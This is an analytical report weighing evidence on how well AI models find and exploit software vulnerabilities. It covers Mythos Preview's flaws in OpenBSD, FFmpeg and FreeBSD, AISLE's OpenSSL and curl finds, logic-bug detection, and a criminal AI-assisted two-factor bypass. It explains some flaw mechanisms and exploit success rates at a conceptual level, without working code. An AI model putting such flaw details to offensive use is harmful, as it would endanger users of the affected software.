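### How Anthropic tested Mythos Preview

Anthropic published the best-known test of AI on code that experts had already searched for years in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several weeks of work with a general-purpose model that the company had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic gave the model first to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before others had models of similar ability.

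To rule out that the model was merely remembering published flaws, the researchers had it look for zero-days in real software. They mainly describe memory-safety bugs, partly because sanitizers can confirm them and the team had long experience of judging them. They also say that experts have audited these programs so often that almost all the trivial bugs are gone, and whatever remains must be hard to find. This last reason bears directly on the sceptical argument, but it is an assumption. As the GStreamer case showed, we can't infer from years of testing how well anyone had searched the particular lines where a flaw turned up.

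The researchers used a simple harness that ran each agent in a container, a sealed-off environment without internet access, with the program and its source code. Each agent received a short instruction to find a vulnerability, then read the code, looked for possible flaws and ran the program to test them. It either submitted a report with a proof of concept or stated that it had found nothing. The researchers assigned each agent a different file so that hundreds of agents would not find the same bug. The model had already scored the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and the agents began with the highest-scoring files. A final agent reviewed the reports and filtered out flaws that were real but minor. Human experts checked the most severe of the remaining flaws before Anthropic reported them to maintainers.

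When the study appeared, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic could describe only a few. For some of the others, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the document describing the flaw, so that readers can later check that the company had the document in April. Anthropic chose which cases to describe in detail, so they are better evidence of what the model can do than of how often it does it.

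In a more systematic routine test, Anthropic runs its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into the code, and grades the worst crash from each attempt. Two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest grades. Mythos Preview caused 595, as well as some more severe ones. People already fuzz these projects, so the increase fits Vlcek's picture of better tools exposing new flaws. But about nine in ten entry points yielded no crash, and a mild crash may not be a vulnerability.

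### The old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a heavily audited operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw was in the code for TCP, the protocol computers use to check that data sent over the internet has arrived. In one common extension of TCP, the receiving computer reports which stretches of data it has received, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps.

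OpenBSD checked the end of each reported stretch but not the beginning. This omission was normally harmless, because a stretch that starts too early has the same effect as a correct one. A second mistake, in the code that updates the list of gaps, could cause a crash only if a single number was low enough to pass one test and high enough to pass another. That seemed impossible, but computers store these numbers in a fixed amount of space, and OpenBSD's method of comparing them gave wrong answers when they were extremely far apart. Genuine traffic never contains such numbers, but the missing check allowed an attacker to send one. A reviewer who noticed either mistake would have had good reason to dismiss it, because seeing the danger required connecting both mistakes with the comparison error.

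An attacker could use the flaw to remotely and repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP. That could bring down a company's network, but it would not give the attacker access to the machine's data or control over it. This flaw was still the most critical one the researchers found in OpenBSD.

The 16-year-old flaw was in FFmpeg, the audio and video software in which Big Sleep had also found vulnerabilities. Researchers have written whole papers on how to fuzz programs of this kind. Fuzzing missed the flaw even though it was in the decoder for H.264, a very popular video format, whereas in GStreamer fuzzing had missed code that received little attention.

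H.264 divides each frame of a video into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice each part of the picture belongs to. One number in the table is reserved for parts that don't belong to any slice yet. But FFmpeg sets no upper limit on slice numbers, so in a frame with enough slices, a real slice receives the reserved number. The decoder then treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes outside its memory. The SQLite flaw of 2024 also came from confusing a special marker with an ordinary number.

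Real videos have only a few slices per frame. A fuzzer that randomly alters them is very unlikely to produce a valid frame with an enormous number of slices. The usual coverage measures would not guide it there either, because ordinary videos already run the same lines of code. Human reviewers may have missed the flaw because it arose in two stages. The marker dates from 2003, and it became dangerous only when a programmer reorganised the code in 2010.

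Carlini and colleagues did not consider this flaw critical. It lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, and they thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from it. Both cases show that a model can find mistakes that careful people had missed for years, and the FFmpeg flaw had also survived heavy fuzzing. The cases are weaker evidence that the model finds serious flaws in such code, because neither flaw gave an attacker an obvious way to break into a machine.

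### What it cost to find one flaw

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000. As Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The agents were working on different files, so most of them were not looking at the code that contained this flaw. Someone searching OpenBSD for an unknown flaw has to pay for the failed runs too, so $20,000 is the figure to compare with the cost of an expert audit or a long fuzzing campaign. The $50 is roughly what the search would have cost someone who already knew where to look.

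The larger sum also paid for several dozen other findings. If there were 36 of them, the average would be about $540 per finding, but that average counts a minor bug the same as the TCP flaw. The sum covers only the runs, not the time of the researchers, the experts who check reports and the maintainers. It also comes from a single search, which found the TCP flaw once in a thousand attempts. Luck plays a large part in such a result, and another team that spent the same amount might find the flaw after fifty runs or not at all.

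If returns fall, the cost per flaw will rise each time someone searches the same code with the same model. A cost figure from the first search alone cannot show whether this happens.

### OpenSSL and Firefox

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL's developers announced twelve vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE's system had found. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) reproduces the company's account. Three of the flaws dated from between 1998 and 2000, and one was older than OpenSSL, which had inherited it from an earlier library. Google's security teams and others had audited the code over two decades, and fuzzers had run on it for millions of CPU-hours. Schneier agreed with AISLE that this is what AI security research looks like when it works.

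OpenSSL rated one of the twelve High. It affected the reading of a certain kind of encrypted or signed message, and an attacker might have been able to exploit it remotely without a valid key. NIST, the American standards agency, scored it 9.8 out of 10. This confirmed flaw comes close to being a counterexample to the simple sceptical argument that AI should not find serious flaws in code that experts have examined for years. Of the other eleven, Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, rates one Moderate, a flaw in the handling of files that hold keys and certificates, and Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* describes the rest as low-severity. Several were in code for stored keys, timestamps and signed documents, which an ordinary secure web connection uses little or not at all, so experts may have searched that code much less thoroughly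 than the library as a whole.

The January release was the second of three consecutive releases that fixed flaws found by AISLE. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that the company found three of the four vulnerabilities OpenSSL fixed in September 2025, all twelve in January and five of the seven in April 2026. The totals did not fall steadily, but they also depend on how hard people were searching in each period. Anthropic independently found one of the April flaws, an early example of the rediscovery that has led several organisations to shorten their disclosure periods.

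The numbers are larger for Firefox. Its developer, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. If the earlier search had already removed the easy flaws, the next one should have found fewer. The increase may come partly from a more extensive search as well as a better model. Browsers also change every day, so some of the 271 may have been recent mistakes that experts had not had years to find.

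Paganini (2026), in *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw*, reports Mozilla's remark that elite human researchers could have found every one of these bugs. The benefit was speed, which leaves attackers less time to find a flaw before the developers fix it. Sceptics can reasonably cite this remark against the idea that Mythos Preview has superhuman insight, but it doesn't show that AI can find flaws only in neglected code. Many skilled people examine Firefox, yet nobody had found these bugs. There are few elite researchers, and each can read only so much code, so if anything the remark suggests that human attention had been the limit even in Firefox.

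### One flaw in curl

The strongest evidence on the other side came a month after Anthropic's announcement, from Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl. He had accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation but never received it, and someone else ran a scan for him instead. He described the result on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and the report of 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of review, the curl team accepted one as a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three of the others were documented behaviour, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and nearly all of them were real. Stenberg, who had expected a long list, concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw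 no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools.

In the same article, Stenberg called AI tools significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser, though he had only seen them find new instances of known kinds of error. He doubted that Mythos Preview was a large advance on other AI models, and one possible explanation of the result is that he was right. Anthropic's comparisons of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 suggest a large improvement, but they cover only the company's own models, so they don't show whether Mythos was better than competitors' tools.

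Another explanation is that other AI tools had already searched the code. Over the previous eight to ten months, scans by AISLE, the security firm ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, probably including fixes for a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledged that the first tools had more and easier bugs to find, so a simple count favours whoever searches first. This is the diminishing-returns argument applied to a single project, except that AI tools had found many of the bugs already removed.

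The quality of the code also matters. People have written and rewritten each line of curl about four times on average. According to the scan's report, the project's defensive habits, such as fixed limits on the size of incoming data, prevent the kinds of bug usually found in a program of this size. The scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. In daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg remarks that countless people responded to the Mythos result by repeating that curl is among the most scrutinised code in existence.

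The scan may also have been too limited. Anthropic had used about a thousand runs on OpenBSD and several hundred on FFmpeg, whereas Stenberg received the report of one initial scan. He told a reader that he did not know how much it had cost. According to the report, agents read files in parallel and a main session checked each suspected flaw by rereading the source code. In Anthropic's own study, agents ran the program to test their ideas. A flaw that depends on an unusual order of events is easy to miss when reading code and much easier to see in a running program.

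### What the scan had missed

Later searches showed that the small result in May did not mean that curl was nearly free of vulnerabilities, however well its developers had maintained it. On 24 June, the curl project released a version that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most it had ever announced at once, all rated medium or low (daniel.haxx.se). AISLE (2026) found six of them, including the oldest ever reported in curl. That flaw dated from March 2001, so it was in the code that Mythos scanned in May.

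By late August, curl's developers had used Mythos again, and this time it found nothing. Stenberg wrote on social media that Codex Security's list was empty too. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE then ran its own system and sent curl 29 reports within about a day. The curl team accepted six of the findings as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. This is a company's account of its own success, but the comparison is more credible because Stenberg had published the empty result before AISLE reported anything, and curl's maintainers decided what counted as a vulnerability. AISLE combines several models with its own software, and Fort does not give the cost of the search, so the difference may reflect a better harness, more computing time or a different approach.

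Three weeks later, on 15 September, an Anthropic researcher used the company's new scanning service, OSS Scanner, to report a much more serious problem, a memory-safety flaw that curl rated High. The project had published only two flaws with that rating since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*), and it brought its next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, called the flaw one of the worst in curl in a long time. It could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. But he judged a successful attack unlikely, because so many conditions would have to be right, and thought a crash was more likely.

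The flaw affected every version from 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, according to Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026), so it too was in the code that Mythos had scanned in May. The May report had found no flaws of this kind. Anthropic does not say which model OSS Scanner uses, so it is impossible to tell whether a newer model or a more thorough search made the difference. Either way, there was still a flaw for AI to find when the list was empty in August.

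The October release then broke June's record, with 24 vulnerabilities. AISLE says that 18 of them came from an audit it ran after improving its product in late summer. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, confirms that the company found 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl. In May, after almost thirty years of development, the project had published 188 vulnerabilities. By mid-October the total was 239, according to *curl 8.23.0* (Stenberg, 2026). In his weekly letter of 24 October, Stenberg counted another thirteen that were confirmed but not yet published.

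The simple argument doesn't fit the evidence from curl well. The project's developers had been fixing AI-found bugs for a year, and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities was still rising, partly because more people were searching. Vlcek's version fits better, because individual tools did stop finding new bugs while other tools, or improved versions of the same ones, found more.

It is harder to say how many flaws remain. One rough method is to compare the results of independent searches, much as biologists estimate an animal population by marking and recapturing. If two searches each find ten flaws and have five in common, there are probably about twenty that such searches can find. If they share only one, the estimate is about a hundred. Vlcek says that different systems searching the same code produce lists that barely overlap, which would suggest that many flaws remain. But the Linux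 kernel's developers often receive the same AI-found bug from several people at once. Both observations can be correct, because people who give similar instructions to the same public model will tend to find the same flaws. Little overlap can also mean that the tools are good at finding different kinds of flaws, in which case the method overestimates how many remain.

At least for curl, the severity of the findings supports the sceptics more than their number does. Apart from the High flaw, the findings were of medium or low severity, and Fort himself says that curl's remaining vulnerabilities tend to be in narrow configurations that limit their practical effect. In November, OSS Scanner reported 45 more supposed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) called findings at that level "trivial" and said the project might reconsider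 taking part if they continued. By then the team had raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so the November figure is not directly comparable with earlier ones.

FFmpeg has not followed the same pattern. In August, four months after Anthropic described its several hundred runs on FFmpeg, AISLE announced six more vulnerabilities there that it listed as high or critical, including one that had survived for 19 years. Its list for November contains more memory-safety bugs in FFmpeg, many with scores of 8.5 out of 10. Some of these are weak evidence about old code. One is in the decoder for VVC, a video format that dates only from 2020.

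## Are the gains confined to kinds of flaw that are easy to recognise or confirm?

The flaws that AI systems found in SQLite, OpenBSD and FFmpeg were all mistakes in handling memory. Each one made the program crash, so people could confirm it without relying on the model's judgement. Sceptics think models succeed where a machine can check the answer, and will do much worse on logic bugs.

### The argument step by step

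Agents improve by testing their guesses, and wrong guesses do little harm if a test can reject them automatically. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found. All proved real, which the researchers credit to the sanitizer.

Logic bugs have no such general test. According to CSET, agents are still limited by the traditional tools they operate, so even a fuzzer run by an AI can find only certain types of flaw. An agent looking for logic bugs therefore produces a list of suspected flaws that somebody has to judge one by one. If this is right, most confirmed bugs found by AI should be memory-safety bugs, however many possible logic bugs the models report.

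The first step is sound, but the second is only partly true, because machines can also confirm some flaws that have nothing to do with memory. In an injection flaw, for instance, a program runs a user's input as a command, perhaps on its database. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, classes these flaws as machine-verifiable because a suitable input can demonstrate them, and automated scanners have found them for years.

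Some logic bugs are also easy to confirm. Getting into an account without the password demonstrates a flaw in almost any program. But on the library website from the first section, only someone who knows the library's rules would see that cancelling another person's reservation is wrong. Logic bugs become harder to confirm as the broken rule becomes more specific to one program.

A flaw can be easy to confirm but hard to find, contrary to another of the argument's assumptions. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an article on the website of Imperial College London's computing department, describes an example from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The colour-management library Little CMS checks an image's format before starting work, but one special case skips part of the check. Code in a different file later reads past the end of its memory. An agent that reads the check judges its reasoning plausible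 and looks no further. A fuzzer gets no signal that the skipped check matters, so it stops exploring that path too early. A sanitizer could have confirmed the flaw at once, but only after something had triggered it.

The article also describes CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore that creates new oracles. When its agent judges a piece of code safe, it must add the assumption behind that judgement to the program as a check, which a fuzzer then tries to break. The system found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them. The checks were mostly simple, such as an upper limit on a number, and a model that misinterprets the program will write a check containing the same error. Even so, a lack of oracles is partly an engineering problem that a better harness can reduce.

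### What researchers choose to look for

People decide where models search, and their choices affect which flaws appear in the published record. Carlini and colleagues rank their reasons for concentrating on memory-safety bugs. The first two are that most critical software uses C and C++ and that the bugs remaining there are difficult. Ease of checking and the team's own experience, both mentioned in the previous section, come third and fourth. The team's experience is not evidence of what the model can or cannot do.

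Other researchers have made similar choices. Mosk quotes a different text in which Anthropic says it searched for memory corruption because such flaws are easy to validate. Mosk also notes that the CyberGym benchmark scores AI agents by whether they trigger a crash in a memory checker.

At first sight, the published totals strongly support the sceptics. In Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, an analysis by a security company, memory corruption makes up 50.1% of the weakness labels on AI-discovered CVEs, compared with 18.4% for all CVEs in 2026. But the picture depends on the comparison group:

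| Group of vulnerabilities | Share that are memory-safety bugs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered CVEs | 50.1% | Securin |
| All CVEs of 2026 | 18.4% | Securin |
| 13 organisations with early access to Mythos Preview, January 2024 to March 2026 | 33.0% | Mosk |
| Chinese firms, same period | 41.1% | Mosk |
| C and C++ code | about 70% | *FuzzingBrain V2* |

(The definitions differ slightly, so small differences between rows mean little.)

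The catalogue as a whole contains many flaws in small web programs. Outside the 13 organisations and the Chinese firms, Mosk traces a third of the earlier CVEs to three bodies that specialise in such programs and in add-ons for the website software WordPress. Anthropic's team instead searched operating systems and media software. Even an unbiased search of C and C++ code alone would reach about 70%. The 50.1% therefore reflects where people point these systems more than what the systems can recognise.

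Securin adds that the share of injection flaws moves in the opposite direction. This counts against the sceptical argument, because injection flaws are also easy to confirm and should be plentiful if ease of confirmation mattered most. The choice of software explains both results better than ease of confirmation does.

The record is also very incomplete. Lbath and colleagues found that only 2.4% to 2.8% of CVE records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as the finder, and that those records come from a few dozen organisations a quarter. If a few of these organisations changed what they searched, the proportions could change.

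### Logic bugs that models have found

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also found many logic bugs. In web applications, it found several ways for a stranger to become an administrator, and other ways to log in without the password or the second security code. In widely used cryptography libraries, it found errors in the code that implemented sound encryption methods. These errors could let an attacker decrypt private traffic or forge certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. The model also found a logic bug in the Linux kernel, which normally hides where its code sits in memory but was written to disclose an address that revealed this location.

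The researchers attribute these finds to the model's ability to infer what code is for. For example, it can infer that a login function should admit only authorised people, and so detect a route that admits others. They say it can "reliably distinguish" what code is meant to do from what it does, but give no error rate. They also concede that without a sanitizer they lost their nearly perfect way of checking its reports.

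The researchers gave no details or totals for the web flaws because nobody had patched them when they published in April 2026. One of the cryptography flaws, a critical flaw that let an attacker bypass a certificate check, had become public the morning they published. The 13-year-old Chrome flaw described earlier is a better-documented example, from another company, of a flaw that a sanitizer can't detect.

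Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, built a test from 95 published vulnerabilities that the company AISLE attributes to its own AI system. Of these, 37 were failures of authentication (establishing who someone is) or authorisation (deciding what that person may do), and all 37 had received CVEs. AISLE chose the programs and kept only the flaws it could reproduce in a suitable version, so 37 out of 95 is not a general rate, but it is far too many to dismiss as a few lucky finds.

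None of this shows that AI reports of logic bugs are as trustworthy as reports of memory-safety bugs. In the Mythos scan of curl, three of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities were documented behaviour, so the model had misjudged what the developers intended, a mistake that a sanitizer can't correct. Five reports are too few to estimate a rate, and no source compares confirmation rates for the two kinds of flaw in a larger sample.

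### A two-factor bypass in criminal hands

Criminals have apparently used AI to exploit a logic bug too. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, several prominent cybercriminals planned a mass attack together. Google's analysts examined exploits connected with the plan and found that one, a Python script, used a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. Google did not name the tool or the criminals.

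The script got past two-factor authentication, the second check that many services make after the password, often with a code sent to a phone. An attacker still needed a valid username and password, but the second check is meant to protect accounts whose passwords have been stolen, and the exploit removed that protection. Google helped the vendor deal with the flaw and believes its discovery may have stopped the attack before it began. It was the first time the group had identified attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop.

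The flaw came from a developer's decision to trust something the program should have checked. The code generally enforced the second check but contained a fixed exception to it. The program did not misuse memory or mishandle badly formed input.

Google argues that language models suit such flaws better than older tools do. Fuzzers look for crashes, and this flaw caused none. Static analysers are good at spotting data that reaches a dangerous operation, which was not the problem here. An ordinary scanner would not flag the code, but a model can infer from it that the developer meant everyone to pass the second check, and notice that the exception defeats that purpose.

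Google concluded with "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model, probably not its own Gemini, to help find the flaw as well as exploit it. It based this on features of the exploit script such as many explanatory notes like those in teaching material, a severity score that the model had apparently made up, and a tidy textbook layout.

Those signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have noticed the exception and then asked a model for the code. Google's account of why a model could have found the flaw is plausible, but the case is less direct evidence about discovery than Anthropic's or AISLE's finds. The flaw was also a fairly favourable one for a model, since the rule was obvious and the exception that broke it was written into the code.

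### Results by type of flaw

Mosk made the broadest comparison, between the 13 organisations with early access to Mythos Preview, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. He counted each group's published vulnerabilities from October 2025 to September 2026, about six months either side of the model's launch, and estimated how much more the first group's numbers had grown.

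| Type of flaw | Estimated increase relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| Memory-safety bugs | about 90% |
| All other flaws | about 115% |
| Flaws that a machine can confirm | about 130% |
| Flaws that no automatic test can confirm | about 105% |

The last row includes missing authorisation checks, broken authentication, weak cryptography and race conditions (flaws that occur when two operations happen in an unlucky order). Its estimate is close enough to that of the row above for chance to explain the difference, whereas it should lag far behind if the sceptical argument is right. Memory-safety bugs also rose no faster than everything else.

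But Mosk counted all published vulnerabilities, regardless of who or what found them. The organisations' own teams, which had the model, accounted for about a third of the increase. Outside researchers without the model reported about three times as many flaws as before, and may have used public models or none. The estimated effect also depends on the comparison group. A shorter comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms put the increase in total disclosures at only about 40%. The breakdown by type is still valuable because it does not rely on what AI companies chose to publish about their models. Lbath and colleagues found something similar across the whole catalogue, where new records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, with increases in every class of flaw.

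HoF-Bench tests recognition more directly. Simecek and colleagues gave ten small, inexpensive models the files containing each of the 95 flaws, without saying what was wrong, and had each model examine them four times. The models could read the code but not run it, so they had no sanitizer. A larger model was given the answers and checked whether each report described the right flaw.

The programming language explained over twice as much of the variation in difficulty as the type of flaw did. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript programs, 63% of those in PHP and 31% of those in C. The pattern held for authentication and authorisation flaws alone. On average, 8.1 of the ten models found each such flaw in JavaScript, compared with 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C.

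Simecek and colleagues suggest that the code determining whom a web application trusts is usually in the files the models received, whereas a flaw in C often depends on information built up over many steps outside those files. Larger files were also harder for the models. On this evidence, how much of the program a reader must keep in mind to see a flaw matters more than whether the flaw breaks a memory rule or an access rule.

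The test favours AI because it includes only flaws that an AI system had already found, which leaves out the logic bugs that defeat such systems. The models were also told which files to examine and may have seen the published flaws in training. The test does not measure false alarms, so a maintainer cannot use it to judge how many reports to believe. When the models received background notes on the code, they produced about four separate findings for every flaw they rediscovered, and nobody checked whether the others were real. The results are still good evidence that even cheap models can recognise many access-control flaws without an oracle.

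Another comparison, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), breaks down results on JavaScript code by type of flaw. It treats the findings of Snyk's own static analyser as the correct answers, so the analyser automatically scores 100%. It is therefore a poor test of whether agents or static analysers are better, but it does suggest that they miss different types of flaw.

### Where the reported limits lie

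Google Threat Intelligence Group praises models for finding flaws like the two-factor bypass, but says they struggle with complex authorisation in large organisations. Whether an employee may open a file can depend on her department, her current project and whether a manager has delegated a task to her. Some of these rules may be in a database or another system, and others may exist only as company policy, so an agent that has read the whole program may still be unable to tell who should have access. CSET likewise singles out flaws that appear only when an application interacts with other systems.

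This limit could be important because roughly half of all high and critical findings in bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, now involve broken access control, according to Security Boulevard's *Are There IDORs Lurking in Your Code?* (2026). The same article says that models are finding some of these flaws. Google gives no figures for how often models fail on the complex cases.

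Part of the difficulty may be that models don't look for the right thing. Google saw attackers experimenting with a collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases, which they could give to a model to help it notice logic flaws it might otherwise overlook. Google does not report how well this worked. Past cases can show a model what kinds of mistake to look for, but they don't include a particular company's access rules.

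Another limit is that Google still relies on fuzzing to find Chrome bugs that arise between distant, seemingly unrelated parts of the browser. A fuzzer can try two features together many times without any analysis of why they might interfere with each other. An agent that chooses its tests by reasoning about the code may never try that combination.

Models struggle to reach the flaws behind the crashes that fuzzers find this way, as they did in Little CMS. If machine confirmation were the deciding factor, they should do well on these crashes. Google's Chrome team says that the models checking new changes can nonetheless catch some distant interactions, where a small edit makes previously safe code elsewhere dangerous. The team says traditional static analysis misses these cases, but it publishes no comparison of the two methods on the same bugs.

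Physical side channels are further from the software flaws that most AI systems look for. A chip can leak a secret key through its power use, the signals it gives off or the time it takes to calculate. Poschmann, in *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal*, argues that language models have less to add here because their great advantage is connecting information across millions of lines of code. Side-channel researchers work on a fairly small piece of mathematics, using careful measurements and existing statistical methods. He expects AI to speed up parts of this work but not transform it.

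Poschmann is an executive at PQShield, a cryptographic security company, so he has a commercial interest in specialists still being needed. He also presents no measurements. His argument is less persuasive as evidence that AI can't do the work than as an explanation of why it would add less to existing methods.

### New flaws and new kinds of flaw

Stenberg said in May 2026 that he had seen AI tools find only new instances of known kinds of error. This objection is separate from the one about oracles, because a model might be equally good at finding memory-safety bugs and logic bugs and still never find a type of flaw that people had not already described.

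New kinds of flaw occasionally appear. Spectre, which researchers made public in 2018, exploited the way processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need next. It led people to look for similar leaks in many other designs. Discovering a new kind of flaw is quite different from finding another missing length check, even a well-hidden one.

Most cases are harder to classify, because the answer depends on how broadly one defines a kind of flaw. The OpenBSD flaw ended in a familiar type of memory error, but it required an unusual combination of two mistakes and a faulty comparison. It would count as ordinary if judged by its final effect, but might count as new if judged by the reasoning needed to find it. The catalogue's labels can't resolve this, because they come from a list of known types. Simecek and colleagues' 95 flaws fall under 39 of these labels, and a new kind of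 flaw would probably receive the nearest existing one.

Human researchers would also rarely meet Stenberg's standard, given CSET's point that most discoveries are variants. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 human discoveries is a new kind of flaw. Lbath and colleagues counted 2,290 CVE records that named an AI finder in the first ten months of 2026. At the human rate, we would expect about 0.2 new kinds among them, so finding none would be very weak evidence that AI does worse than humans. Showing that AI has a limit humans don't share would require comparing a much larger number of AI finds with a similar set of human ones.

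The large studies from November 2026 contain no clear counterexample to Stenberg's remark, but they weren't designed to find one. Lbath and colleagues grade AI systems by how independently they work and how often they are right, and Mosk sorts flaws into existing types. The searches had a similar bias. Anthropic asked each agent to find a vulnerability in a particular program, and an ordinary memory error met that request. The people who discovered Spectre were studying how processors work, and a fairer test of originality would give an agent a similarly open question.

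## Do difficult exploits still need long expert effort?

After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit to take control of a system. Sceptics have long considered writing exploits the hardest part of this work for language models, and until early 2026 most of the published evidence supported that view.

### Why exploitation is harder than discovery

A memory-safety bug usually lets an attacker do one forbidden thing, such as read some memory or overwrite a few bytes. Carlini and colleagues explain that one such ability is rarely much use alone when all of a system's defences are on. Suppose the flaw in the recipe program lets an attacker overwrite any part of memory. The operating system has shuffled the locations of everything in memory, so the attacker doesn't know where to write and needs another flaw that reveals a location. Escaping from a sandbox may take a third flaw, and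 gaining an administrator's powers a fourth.

Someone looking for flaws can fail many times and still succeed, because one crash is enough to show that a flaw exists. An exploit, however, fails if any of its steps fails. If it takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time would complete it in about 0.6% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time would do so in about 60%. Agents can retry a step, so actual results will not follow this arithmetic closely. But it explains how success at exploitation can stay near zero for years and then rise abruptly, even if models improve steadily.

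Carlini and colleagues also distinguish defences that are hard barriers from those that mainly make an attacker's work tedious. They count shuffling memory locations as a hard barrier, because an attacker who cannot learn the locations is stuck. Tedious defences work because people run out of time or patience, and Carlini and colleagues expect these defences to become considerably weaker against attackers who can run many copies of a model. Some of the long expert effort that exploits require is tedious work of this kind.

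### The gap in 2024 and early 2026

The best-known early result seemed to show that exploitation was already easy. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 disclosed flaws, many of them in web software. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the published description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. The other models they tested exploited none.

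The fall from 13 to one suggests that GPT-4 had more trouble finding these flaws than exploiting them. That is plausible for simple web flaws, which need only short exploits, but in a browser or an operating system one would expect exploiting a flaw to be harder than finding it. The paper was evidence that a model could use a published description to attack weakly defended software, but it provided little evidence about layered defences. The sample was also small. With only 15 flaws, each one changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

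In early 2026, vulnerabilities in harder targets were still more difficult to exploit than to find. Claude Opus 4.6 found many real bugs in Firefox, but Anthropic's researchers wrote that it was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. They asked it to write working exploits for the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

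### 181 working exploits for the same flaws

A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported on the same experiment with Mythos Preview. The model produced a working exploit 181 times. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, but did not complete an exploit.

The article does not give the exact number of attempts, so we cannot calculate a precise success rate. The 181 successes are also a count of attempts, not of separate flaws, so a few unusually exploitable flaws could account for many of them. Even so, the difference between two and 181 is much too large to be due to chance.

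The exploits ran against a program that imitated the part of Firefox 147 that handles web pages, without the sandbox that normally confines it or the browser's other layered defences. An attacker using one of these exploits on a real Firefox user would still have had to escape the sandbox. Mozilla had also fixed the flaws in version 148. The result shows that Mythos Preview could do one difficult stage of a browser attack, turning a memory error into the ability to run its own code. Both models were tested under these easier conditions, so the comparison between them is still informative.

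Anthropic's routine test on projects from OSS-Fuzz grades each crash a model causes on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control over which instructions the program runs next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview caused a handful of crashes at the third and fourth levels, and reached the fifth on ten fully patched programs.

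Those ten takeovers came from about 7,000 starting points, or one in 700. The model had only one attempt at each, and many of them may lead to no exploitable flaw, so this ratio doesn't show how often it fails at exploitation. The same test also produced 595 mild crashes, so even for Mythos Preview a crash was far more common than a takeover.

### Exploits against complete systems

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from Mythos Preview's exploits for zero-days. Carlini and colleagues say that these exploits, unlike the Firefox ones, worked against systems with every defence switched on.

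The best-documented exploit attacks FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of an affected server without logging in. The researchers used the same harness as for OpenBSD, but also asked the model to write exploits so that they could report the most severe flaws first. The model searched hundreds of files over several hours and delivered a finished exploit without any human help after the initial request.

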